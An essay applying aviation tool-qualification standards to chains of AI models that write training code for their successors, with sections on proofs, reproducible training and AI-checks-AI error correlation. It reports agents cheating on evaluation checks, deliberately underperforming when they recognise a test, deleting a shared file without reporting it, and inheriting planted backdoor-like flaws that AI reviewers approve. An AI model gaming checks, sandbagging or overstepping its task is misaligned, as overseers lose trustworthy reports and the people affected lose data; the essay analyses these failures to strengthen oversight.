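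The problem matters most for cheating, which here means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

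Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

These rates help a buyer compare models, but they fall far short of the evidence qualification would need. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would make 125 runs, and even if a model never cheated in any of them, the result would only support the claim that its cheating rate is below about 2.4%. More variants would add runs but not new kinds of situation. The scenarios are also designed to give the model opportunities to cheat, so the rate in everyday work could be quite different.

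The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute warns that a model may seem to have an ability because it exploited the test. CyberScoop reports that the models in the AISI study did not acknowledge their cheating, and that more capable models were no more prone to it. The researchers suspect that training methods are responsible.

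#### Models that recognise tests

A further problem is that Claude Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, as Anthropic reported in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers this a reason for less confidence in predictions of how the model will behave in real use.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic examines internal states too. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema finds the wording of these results unclear. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test, so nobody can correct the test results for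 the effect.

A small experiment suggests the effect could be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task in which they could cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

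The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold, and a developer who had shown that version 5.1 was insensitive to this cue would have been wrong to assume the same of version 5.2.

The problem also occurs outside Anthropic. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, describes Apollo Research's evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark, in which the model named the evaluator in its written reasoning and deliberately underperformed.

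A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by collecting evidence from real work. It would let the agent do its normal jobs, then choose some finished jobs at random and have people verify them completely. The model could not distinguish these jobs from the others while working, because the developer would choose them only afterward. Aviation's rules on service history follow a similar logic.

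The sampling would have to continue as long as the developer relied on the agent, because new kinds of work could bring new kinds of error. Its reliability would also depend on the people doing the verification. When peralice first looked at the runs in which an automated grader had reported cheating by Fable 5.2, the reports looked mistaken. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code.

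### What could be qualified today

| Level | Aviation tools at this level | What a language model lacks | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQL-1 and TQL-2 | Tools that write Level A or B software | All that TQL-3 requires, with more independent checking | No |
| TQL-3 | Tools that write Level C software | A design and code that trace to requirements | No |
| TQL-4 | Tools that write Level D software, and checkers at Levels A and B whose results replace other checks | A complete description of its functions | No |
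| TQL-5 | All other checkers | No specific document, but it needs a narrow, testable use | Perhaps |

The coding-standard checker is a reasonable candidate for TQL-5. The team would run a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, with reproducible output and strict limits on inputs and outputs. It would compare the model's findings with those of human reviewers on a large sample of the project's own code. It would also have to persuade the authority to accept a requirement that allows a certain rate of error. Finally, it would have to analyse the model's known problems, which is difficult because the main one is that the model sometimes gives wrong answers for no apparent reason. No published case shows an authority accepting this approach.

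An authority would have good grounds to refuse to qualify a language model even if the team met all 14 objectives at TQL-5. According to Pothon, the committee intended TQL-5 to be about as demanding as DO-178B's rules for verification tools, which allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. Black-box tests were adequate partly because those tools were ordinary programs, which would treat similar inputs in similar ways. TQL-5 also applies to checkers for Level A software, so a language model qualified at this level could miss an error in a flight control program.

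These results mean that AI developers couldn't qualify the tools that most influence a successor model. Coding agents that write training code, generators of training data and models that grade answers during training all fall under Criterion 1, which requires TQL-4 or stricter. An agent that only writes tests might qualify at TQL-5, as long as nobody drops another check because the tests pass. An evaluation harness is usually an ordinary program, which its developer could qualify to TQL-4 in the usual way. If a language model grades the answers, as on some of the benchmarks Chen, Wen and Kirchner used, that part could reach TQL-5 at best. For a model at Level A, the developer then couldn't use the score to justify skipping any other test.

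## Tools that help to build other tools

Aviation engineers use tools to build their tools. For example, another program generated about half of QGen, the code generator that AdaCore was preparing for qualification at TQL-1. A mistake in that program could have put a fault into QGen, and QGen could have passed it on to flight software. This situation is the nearest thing in aviation to AI systems that build AI systems, and DO-330 has a rule for it.

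### The rule in DO-330

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), an information paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, quotes the rule from section 4.4.e of DO-330. The condition for needing qualification is the same as in DO-178C, but the level depends on what the helper tool could do to the tool under qualification:

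- A helper that could introduce an error needs the same TQL as the tool it helps to build.
- A helper that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5.

If AdaCore's engineers did not review the generated half of QGen, the program that wrote it would need TQL-1. A program that measured how much of QGen's code the tests exercised would need only TQL-5.

Pothon points out that Criterion 2 does not apply to these helper tools. On a Level A project, a static analyser needs TQL-4 if the team uses its results to justify dropping tests of the flight software. If QGen's developers ran the same analyser on QGen and dropped some of QGen's tests, TQL-5 would be enough. Pothon gives no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that an error the analyser misses in QGen can reach an aircraft only if it affects the code QGen generates for that aircraft and the project's own checks also miss it.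 But the same is true of an error that a helper inserts into QGen, and DO-330 does not lower the required level in that case.

The obligation also stops sooner for checking tools. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, it applies only when the tool being qualified needs TQL-1 to TQL-4, so a team can build and check a TQL-5 tool with any tools. For TQL-1 tools, which can insert errors, the obligation extends back through each earlier tool until it reaches one whose output has been verified. In aviation, it usually reaches such a tool quickly. For example, the developers of the code generator KCG could build it with an unqualified compiler as long as they thoroughly tested the compiled program.

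### Three generations of AI models

No published author appears to have applied this rule to AI models, so the following example is an inference from DO-330. Model 1 writes training code for Model 2, Model 2 writes training code for Model 3, and nobody verifies any of the code. The company developing these models releases Model 3, which belongs at Level A because of its worst credible use.

| Model | What it does | TQL for the model as a tool | TQL for the AI that tests it |
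|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | Serves the public | None, because it is the product | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the result replaces another check |
| Model 2 | Writes code for Model 3 | TQL-1 | TQL-5 |
| Model 1 | Writes code for Model 2 | TQL-1 | TQL-5 |

Model 2 could put an error into the product, so it needs TQL-1 under the adapted Criterion 1. Model 1 could put an error into Model 2, so under DO-330 it needs the same level. The same rule applies to every earlier model, so the oldest in a chain of ten generations would still need TQL-1, even if the company had stopped using it long before. If Model 3 could cause at most major harm (Level C), every earlier model would need TQL-3.

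The company can break the chain by having engineers verify some of the code, and verifying the code closest to the product removes the most obligations. If they verify what Model 1 wrote, Model 1 needs no qualification, but Model 2 still needs TQL-1. If they verify what Model 2 wrote, neither model needs qualification, because the rule applies to Model 1 only while Model 2 is being qualified. Verifying code does not address traits that a model can pass to its successor through training data. The engineers would also have to repeat the work when Model 3 started writing code for Model 4.

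### How inherited flaws add up

A simple equation shows what happens if flaws pass from one generation to the next:

x(n+1) = r · x(n) + u

Here x(n) is the number of undetected flaws in generation n, r is the share of them that reaches the next generation, and u is the number of new flaws that the builder adds and the tests miss. Flaws can be inherited in ordinary ways. For example, if a company reuses its training code, a filter with a reversed comparison will affect every later model until somebody notices the error.

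Applying the equation repeatedly gives:

x(n) = rⁿ · x(0) + u · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), if r is not 1

x(n) = x(0) + n · u, if r = 1

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the number of flaws settles at u / (1 − r). When r is 1, nothing removes a flaw and the number keeps rising. The table starts from no flaws and adds ten per generation. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Generation | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
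|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27 | 30 |
| 5 | 19 | 41 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 65 | 100 |
| Eventually | 20 | 100 | No limit |

A company would have trouble telling r = 0.9 from r = 1 in the first few generations, although the number of flaws eventually stabilizes only with r = 0.9. The share r could even exceed 1 if a flaw in one model caused several in the next. With r = 1.2, the tenth generation would have about 260 flaws. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of such risks, includes the amplification of errors.

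*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied three research systems in which a coding agent scores itself on practice tasks and then rewrites its own instructions or tools, while the underlying language model stays the same. The researchers supplied practice tasks that rewarded an insecure way of writing code, and later versions of the agents also wrote code that way on ordinary tasks. In one system, this happened only after the researchers changed the agent's built-in instructions.

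They then let one flawed agent from each system continue on sound tasks for about four to ten more generations. All three agents kept the flaw, and each wrote insecure code in at least 28 of 30 attempts. A general set of security tasks made almost no difference. Tasks designed against this flaw reduced the insecure results to 8 of 30 in one system and to none in the other two, but designing them required knowing the flaw. So r was close to 1 for a flaw that nobody was looking for. The experiment followed only a few kinds of deliberately planted flaw, and accidental ones may be less persistent.

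Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar calculation, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In it, the accuracy of an alignment technique falls from 99.9% to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. These figures are 0.999⁵⁰ and 0.999⁵⁰⁰, so they assume that nobody repairs any failures. If testing and repair removed half of the inherited failures in each generation, the chance that a given model was misaligned would settle at about 0.2%. The outcome depends far more on whether people find old failures than on the technique's exact accuracy.

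The equation keeps r and u constant, but their real values would change as models improved. It also gives all flaws equal weight, although a single serious flaw could matter more than a hundred small ones. A developer could estimate r for known kinds of flaw by planting harmless examples in its training code and counting how many survive into the next generation.

### Whether TQL-5 is enough for an AI tester

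Better testing lowers both u and r, because it catches new flaws as well as inherited ones. A worse tester alone could raise r from 0.5 to 0.9, which would raise the eventual number of flaws from 20 to 100. Yet DO-330 sets more than five times as many objectives for the model that writes the code as for the one that tests it.

This leniency is defensible as long as the AI tester only reads code and the company keeps its other checks. Such a tester can't make the code worse, so the company loses little if the tester turns out to be poor. Requiring TQL-1 for every AI tester would also give companies a reason to use fewer of them.

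AI testers often edit as well as read. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the company used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure its capabilities. Under DO-330's rule, a model that can edit a tool is itself a tool that can introduce errors into it, whatever its assigned role.

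A tester's results may also determine which model writes the next generation's code. A tester that consistently favors models with a certain flaw will spread that flaw almost as effectively as if it had inserted the flaw itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* adds that developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if they revise it using outputs it previously selected.

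In one of the systems that Roesner and Kohno studied, a panel of three AI reviewers assessed each change the agent proposed to itself and approved the changes that made it insecure. In one run, the agent described the behaviour as bad security practice and proposed a correction, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the flaw remained. The researchers then added a fourth reviewer to check only security. It approved the insecure change in the first generation, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its practice tasks, but required a safer version in the second.

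A rule for AI developers should apply Criterion 2 to every generation, so that an AI tester needs TQL-4 whenever its result replaces another check. This would also close a gap in DO-330, which allows an unqualified AI to write a TQL-5 tester. A tester that decides alone which model will build the next one should need the same level as the builder. Language models can't currently reach TQL-4, so people or ordinary programs would have to make these decisions, although they could consider an AI tester's findings.

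### Thompson's compiler

The obvious place to start the chain is a generation whose code people wrote or verified themselves. Anthropic's coding agents wrote only a few per cent of its merged code in early 2025, so the company could perhaps look for a starting point before then. But clean source code does not guarantee that the programs built from it are clean, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a famous lecture.

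*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains that programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to build the new one. Information can then remain in the compiler after it is removed from the source code. For example, a compiler must translate the symbol for a vertical tab into the number 11. A programmer first writes 11 in the source code and builds a new compiler. That compiler can translate the symbol, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler inherits it.

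Thompson used this effect to hide a flaw. He changed the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change. When the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both changes again. He could then delete them from the source, leaving the source code of both programs clean while the compiled programs still contained the flaw. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

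Thompson did build this compiler, but he never released it externally. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts how it eventually failed. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time someone rebuilt it. Other people noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself, perhaps without ever realising what it was.

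Aviation's source code reviews would not catch a backdoor inserted by a compiler. Tests based on requirements probably wouldn't either, because no requirement mentions the secret password. The check most likely to catch it is the Level A requirement to verify any instructions a compiler adds that don't correspond to source code. DO-330 has no such requirement for tools, so a code generator built with Thompson's compiler could meet all the objectives for checking its source and still contain code its developers never wrote.

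### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler developed the best-known answer, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler to check whether a suspect compiler matches its source code. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, the method works like this:

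1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies, although its instructions will differ from the suspect's because a different compiler produced them.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result of the second step with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden change, it must be identical to the new compiler, because both came from the same source code and the compilers that produced them followed the same rules. If the suspect contains a hidden change like Thompson's, the new compiler won't reproduce it and the comparison will show a difference.

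Wheeler recommends first checking that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself from its source code. A corrupted compiler would also pass this check, but an uncorrupted one often fails it because many organisations don't record everything they need to repeat a build.

The method requires the second compiler to interpret the source code as the suspect compiler does. The compiler that the source code describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The checkers must also have good reason to believe that nothing in the second compiler, the computers or the comparison program would affect the result. The second compiler can be slow, and could even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect these two compilations. Defenders can choose it after the attack, so an attacker can't easily corrupt it in advance.

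John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in an experiment that independently written programs often fail in the same way, which is an objection to this check. Wheeler replies that their programs had to handle a wide range of inputs, while the check uses a single piece of source code. Two compilers might share an ordinary bug, but they are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying change by accident.

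Wheeler proved formally that the method works if its conditions hold, and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one deliberately corrupted compiler. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building an entire operating system, later applied the method. They rebuilt Mes on three Linux-based systems with different versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler considers this evidence useful but limited, because the systems shared many components.

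A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read the source code to find out whether the program is safe, but that is much easier than reading machine instructions.

### Rebuilding a trained model

In a similar check on an AI model, the training code and data would correspond to the source code, the software that runs the training to the compiler, and the weights to the finished program. The first difficulty is reproducing the weights exactly, because the rounding differences that can change a language model's answers also occur in training, where they vary between types of processor. Two runs of the same training process normally produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch would not prove that anything was wrong.

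Researchers have made progress on getting identical results from different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did so on three types of graphics processor by recording how one rounded numbers and having the others follow that record. They trained an image model with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned a language model with 117 million. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, instead wrote a library, RepOps, that carries out each calculation in the same order on any hardware.

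*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn then used RepOps to train a complete language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn also fixed the order of the training data and the way the machines combined their results. Training took 29.5 days on 48 processors, at about five times the cost of ordinary optimised software. Gensyn published the data, the code, a digital fingerprint of the model after every step, and a full copy every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. The run had about 81,000 steps, too many for one machine to replay, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

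Exact rebuilding is therefore possible, although no developer appears to have done it with a frontier model. It would rule out secret departures from the declared recipe by an AI agent or a person, which is one of the problems that matter in a chain of models. For a check as strong as Wheeler's, the auditors would also need a second, independently written version of the training software that produced the same weights. Gensyn's audit uses the same library, RepOps, as the original training, so a flaw in that library could affect both.

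Reviewing the source is much harder for a model. Wheeler's method ends with a program that people can read. Open-1B's equivalent of source code includes 400 billion tokens of training data, and reading them would not tell anyone exactly how the finished model would behave. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model. The audit establishes which data went into the model, but not everything the model learned from that data, so their claim that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present goes too far.

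An exact replay would also repeat any mistake in the recipe. If Model 1 wrote the reversed filter into Model 2's training code, every auditor would run that filter and get the same flawed model. Somebody would have to read the code to find the mistake.

A developer could not solve this problem by asking an unrelated AI model to write a second version of the training code from the same specification, either. In Wheeler's process, two untampered compilers must end up producing identical output because the source code fully determines the result. A specification for training code leaves many choices open, so two untampered versions would produce different weights. The developer could only compare the behaviour of the two trained models, and behavioural tests can miss rare flaws.

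A company can still give the code in its chain a starting point. It could choose one version of its training software, have people verify all of it, use Wheeler's method on the compilers, and verify every later change. The weights have no such starting point. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that inspecting weights is nothing like reviewing code, and that there may be no known-clean copy to compare a suspect model with.

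## Checking the output of an unqualified tool

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if its output isn't verified. A team can therefore leave a generator unqualified and check everything it produces with a second, qualified tool. This option matters to AI developers because no language model can currently meet the requirements for a tool that writes part of the product.

Checking the output can also save a lot of work. On a Level A project, an unchecked code generator needs TQL-1, but a checker needs only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team also uses its result to drop other work. The generator's maker then doesn't have to disclose anything about it. The generator can also change from week to week, because the evidence is for each output, whichever version produced it.

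### The four considerations in FAQ D.7

An appendix to DO-330 discusses this arrangement in a question and answer numbered FAQ D.7. Pothon summarises its four considerations:

- The checker has to cover every verification objective that applies to the generator's output.
- The team has to configure and set up the checker correctly.
- No single error should be able to affect both tools, which the standard calls avoiding a common cause.
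- The generator must not be able to interfere with the checker's operation.

The main concern behind the FAQ was whether the checks cover every objective. DO-178C sets six objectives for source code, and a program that checks one of them earns no certification credit for the other five. If a coding agent wrote the code that commands a drone's avoidance manoeuvre, the team might use a set of checkers like the illustrative one below.

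| Objective for the source code | What a program could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the low-level requirements | Requirements that engineers have written as formal rules | Requirements that exist only in prose |
| Matches the software architecture | Whether calls and data flows agree with the design | Interactions that the design doesn't describe |
| Can be verified | Code that no test could reach | Code that is merely hard to test |
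| Conforms to the coding standard | Exact rules, such as a ban on recursion | Rules that need judgement |
| Traces to the low-level requirements | Whether each function cites a requirement | Whether it cites the right one |
| Is accurate and consistent | Overflow and the use of unset variables | Running time, which depends on the compiled program and the processor |

People would have to fill the gaps in the last column. The gaps also affect how a team should interpret a good result. Zinovyeva and colleagues built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO with checkers that search code for patterns. They left out every rule that requires reasoning about meaning, or about how data moves between functions, because pattern matching can't decide such rules. On the remaining rules, generated C code scored better than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute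 the difference to what the checkers reward and don't consider the generated code better.

Incorrect setup is a more mundane problem. A rule checker with half its rules switched off will pass code it should reject, and its report may look the same as a genuine pass.

Pothon lists separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches as ways to avoid a common cause of errors in both tools. The FAQ also discusses components that both tools use, such as libraries. Suppose a generator and its checker read the design file with the same library, and the library drops the last row of every table. The generator produces no code for that row, and the checker does not report the omission.

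Ordinary tools usually interfere with each other by accident, as when one program overwrites a file that another needs. A coding agent can also change the tests or the checker's settings to make its own work pass, if it can write to the folder that contains them. DO-330 calls for stronger separation, called "independence between tools", when the objective requires independent verification.

FAQ D.7 has limited authority. Pothon notes that none of the FAQs counts as new guidance, and that those in Appendix D apply only to software for aircraft and air traffic systems. An AI industry that adopted DO-330 would have to write its own version of FAQ D.7. No published author appears to have applied the four considerations to AI systems, so the rest of this argument is an inference from them.

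### Proof checkers and verified compilers

Checking an unqualified tool's output works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, someone given the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying them together, without knowing how they were found. Formal proof extends this idea to mathematics and software.

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs in enough detail for a small core program, called the kernel, to check every step. The method that produced the proof can be large and obscure, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned the announcement of a Lean proof made with Claude.

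A mathematician can rely on a proof like this without trusting Claude, or even understanding the argument, if they confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and that the Lean kernel works. The statement of the hypothesis takes only a few lines, and mathematicians agreed on it long ago. Anyone who suspects a fault in the kernel can repeat the check with a separate Lean proof checker written by other programmers. All four considerations in FAQ D.7 are easy to meet here.

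#### CompCert

CompCert applies the same idea to a compiler. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria wrote it to translate C into the instructions of several common processors. They also wrote a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, that any output CompCert produces from a C program with a defined meaning behaves in a way the program allows.

Leroy's team proved some parts of the compiler differently from others. To produce fast code, a compiler has to decide which values to keep in the processor's few registers, and good methods for this are complicated. CompCert uses an unproved program to choose them. A second program, which is proved correct, then checks that the result is equivalent to the original. If the unproved program makes a mistake, compilation stops. This is a small working example of an untrusted generator behind a trusted checker, and the check runs every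 time somebody compiles a program.

The best test of CompCert came from outside the project. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr generated random C programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, many of them in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the proved part translated a program wrongly. Random testing can't show that no errors exist, but this method found errors in every other compiler they tested.

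#### AI-written code with SPARK proofs

SPARK is a restricted version of the programming language Ada. Programmers write contracts, which are rules about what must be true before and after each function runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code obeys them. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, now promotes them as a way to make AI-written code acceptable in safety-critical products. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes its GNAT Foundry product, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proof and requirements.

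AdaCore's accounts are the main evidence for this combination, and AdaCore has a product to sell. They are still informative, partly because one reports a failure. An AdaCore engineer used an AI agent to help write guidance and control software for a simulated Mars rover. According to AdaCore, the agent proved by itself that the code contained no run-time errors, such as overflow. It also wrote contracts describing what the software should do, but had mixed results when it tried to prove them. The failure was visible because the prover didn't accept the unfinished proofs, which an AI reviewer might have accepted.

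Researchers outside AdaCore have tried a similar method. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) had a language model add annotations to SPARK programs so that the prover could verify them. GPT-4o, already an old model by 2026, succeeded in about half the cases. The failures wasted time but did no other harm, since the prover did not accept them.

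SPARK's prover is a much larger program than Lean's kernel. It passes most questions to general-purpose solvers and relies on their answers, so a fault in a solver could produce a false proof. Qualifying the prover would therefore take more work than qualifying the kernel, but it is still an ordinary program that engineers can specify and test.

#### Proofs for existing software

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was that it took experts years, which ruled it out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project Anthropic carried out with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports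 that the proofs came to 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library. Nobody could review that much text, but nobody needs to, because a proof checker can verify the proofs.

Proving properties of the compiled program, rather than its source code, removes the compiler as a possible source of error. The proof would also fail if the program contained a hidden change, like the one Thompson put into his compiler, that broke one of the stated properties.

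### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, but the specification may be wrong. For example, the contract for the function that keeps a signal between a lower and an upper limit might require only that the result lie between the two limits. A function that ignores its input and always returns the lower limit satisfies this contract, and a prover will confirm it. The contract must also require that an input already within the limits be returned unchanged.

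A prover can't detect the missing rule, so somebody has to compare the contract with what the aircraft needs, just as somebody has to review the design model before a qualified code generator translates it. This check gets harder as the product gets more complex. A theorem may take a few lines to state, but specifying a messaging service takes a long description of what an attacker can do and what must stay secret.

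*DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved key security properties of the messaging app Signal's compiled code in four weeks. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, while people wrote 26,000 lines. Reviewing those 26,000 lines is a substantial job, but reviewing the proofs would mean reading 250 times as many. The article argues that the scarce human work has moved from writing code to taking responsibility for the specification. It also points out that the result doesn't prove Signal is secure.

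If the AI writes the specification as well as the code, it can misunderstand the task and put the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. The misunderstanding is a common cause in the sense of FAQ D.7, even though the proof checker is independent. AdaCore's Mars rover project had this weakness because the agent wrote the contracts that described the software's purpose.

AdaCore's *Content by M. Anthony Aiello* describes a project that avoided this problem. AI wrote and proved SPARK code for three standard cryptographic algorithms, AES, SHA-256 and HMAC, without human guidance, but the specifications came from the US National Security Agency, so the AI had no part in deciding what the code should do. Few programs have a specification this good. An AdaCore engineer who set out to translate part of OpenUxAS, a C++ system, into SPARK had very few written requirements to work from.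 AdaCore says that engineers translating earlier parts had to work out what the software should do by carefully reading the existing code, which may itself contain mistakes.

A proof can also be about the wrong thing. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) calls this an excellent way to find bugs but says it doesn't establish that the code is correct. The proof concerns a model the AI wrote, and if that model leaves out a way two operations can collide, the real program can still fail. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this point, but it is true of any proof about a model.

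Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* lists three things that still need checking even with a good specification: the translation into machine code, the program's behaviour when it runs, and possible faults in the prover. SPARK helps with these because engineers can turn the contracts into checks that run during testing. If a contract that the prover accepted fails in testing, there must be a fault somewhere between the proof and the processor.

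### When one AI checks another

Most AI-written work has no formal specification to check it against, and developers increasingly have a second AI model review it instead. This resembles the arrangement in FAQ D.7, but the checker isn't qualified and may make the same mistakes as the generator.

Let p be the share of changes in which the generator makes an error, and m the share of ordinary errors that the checker misses. If the two are independent, the share of changes with an undetected error is p × m. Now suppose that a fraction c of the generator's errors have a cause that also affects the checker, so that the checker misses all of them:

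undetected errors = p × [c + (1 − c) × m]

If the tool makes one error per 100 changes and the checker independently misses one error in 20, one error goes undetected in every 2,000 changes. If a fifth of the errors have a common cause that also makes the checker miss them, about one goes undetected in every 400 changes. Even a checker that catches all the other errors would improve this only to one in 500. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the developer needs to know c, the share of errors with a common cause. Safety engineers make a similar allowance, called a beta factor, for duplicate components that can fail together.

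#### Errors shared by programmers and by models

The classic measurement is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification and without working together. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million inputs.

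Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of these inputs. The students hadn't coordinated or shared code, but they tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

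Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

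*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion and also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both results come from older models and mostly from exam-style questions, so neither gives a value of c for reviewing code in 2026. But they suggest that buying the reviewer from another company won't make it independent.

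#### "Who Verifies the Builder?"

Sion and April (2026) tested AI verification of AI-written code in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. They used three small web services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans, each with a specification of ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program and its own tests for each service. A separate copy of the model, without access to the first copy's conversation, then wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the program. In another condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the verifier.

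To measure how good the tests were, Sion and April prepared 46 faulty variants of correct programs and counted how many each set of tests detected. They repeated the process five times for each service.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

The fresh copy did better on 11 of the 46 faults and worse on one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Many of the extra detections were easy to explain. In the payments service, for example, the first copy correctly tied a repeated payment request to the user but never wrote a test for this, so its tests would have passed a program that tied the request to a single login session and might charge the user twice.

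The fresh copy of Claude detected every fault at least as often as GPT-5.5 did. Sion and April tested only one model from each company, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at the task. The result shows that using a different provider doesn't guarantee a better check, but it doesn't show that doing so is useless.

The experiment provides less evidence about common causes than its design suggests. All the programs Claude wrote were correct, so Sion and April had no real errors to test whether a fresh copy would repeat the original's misunderstandings. Instead, they measured how well the verifier noticed gaps in the tests. They acknowledge this and say harder tasks are needed.

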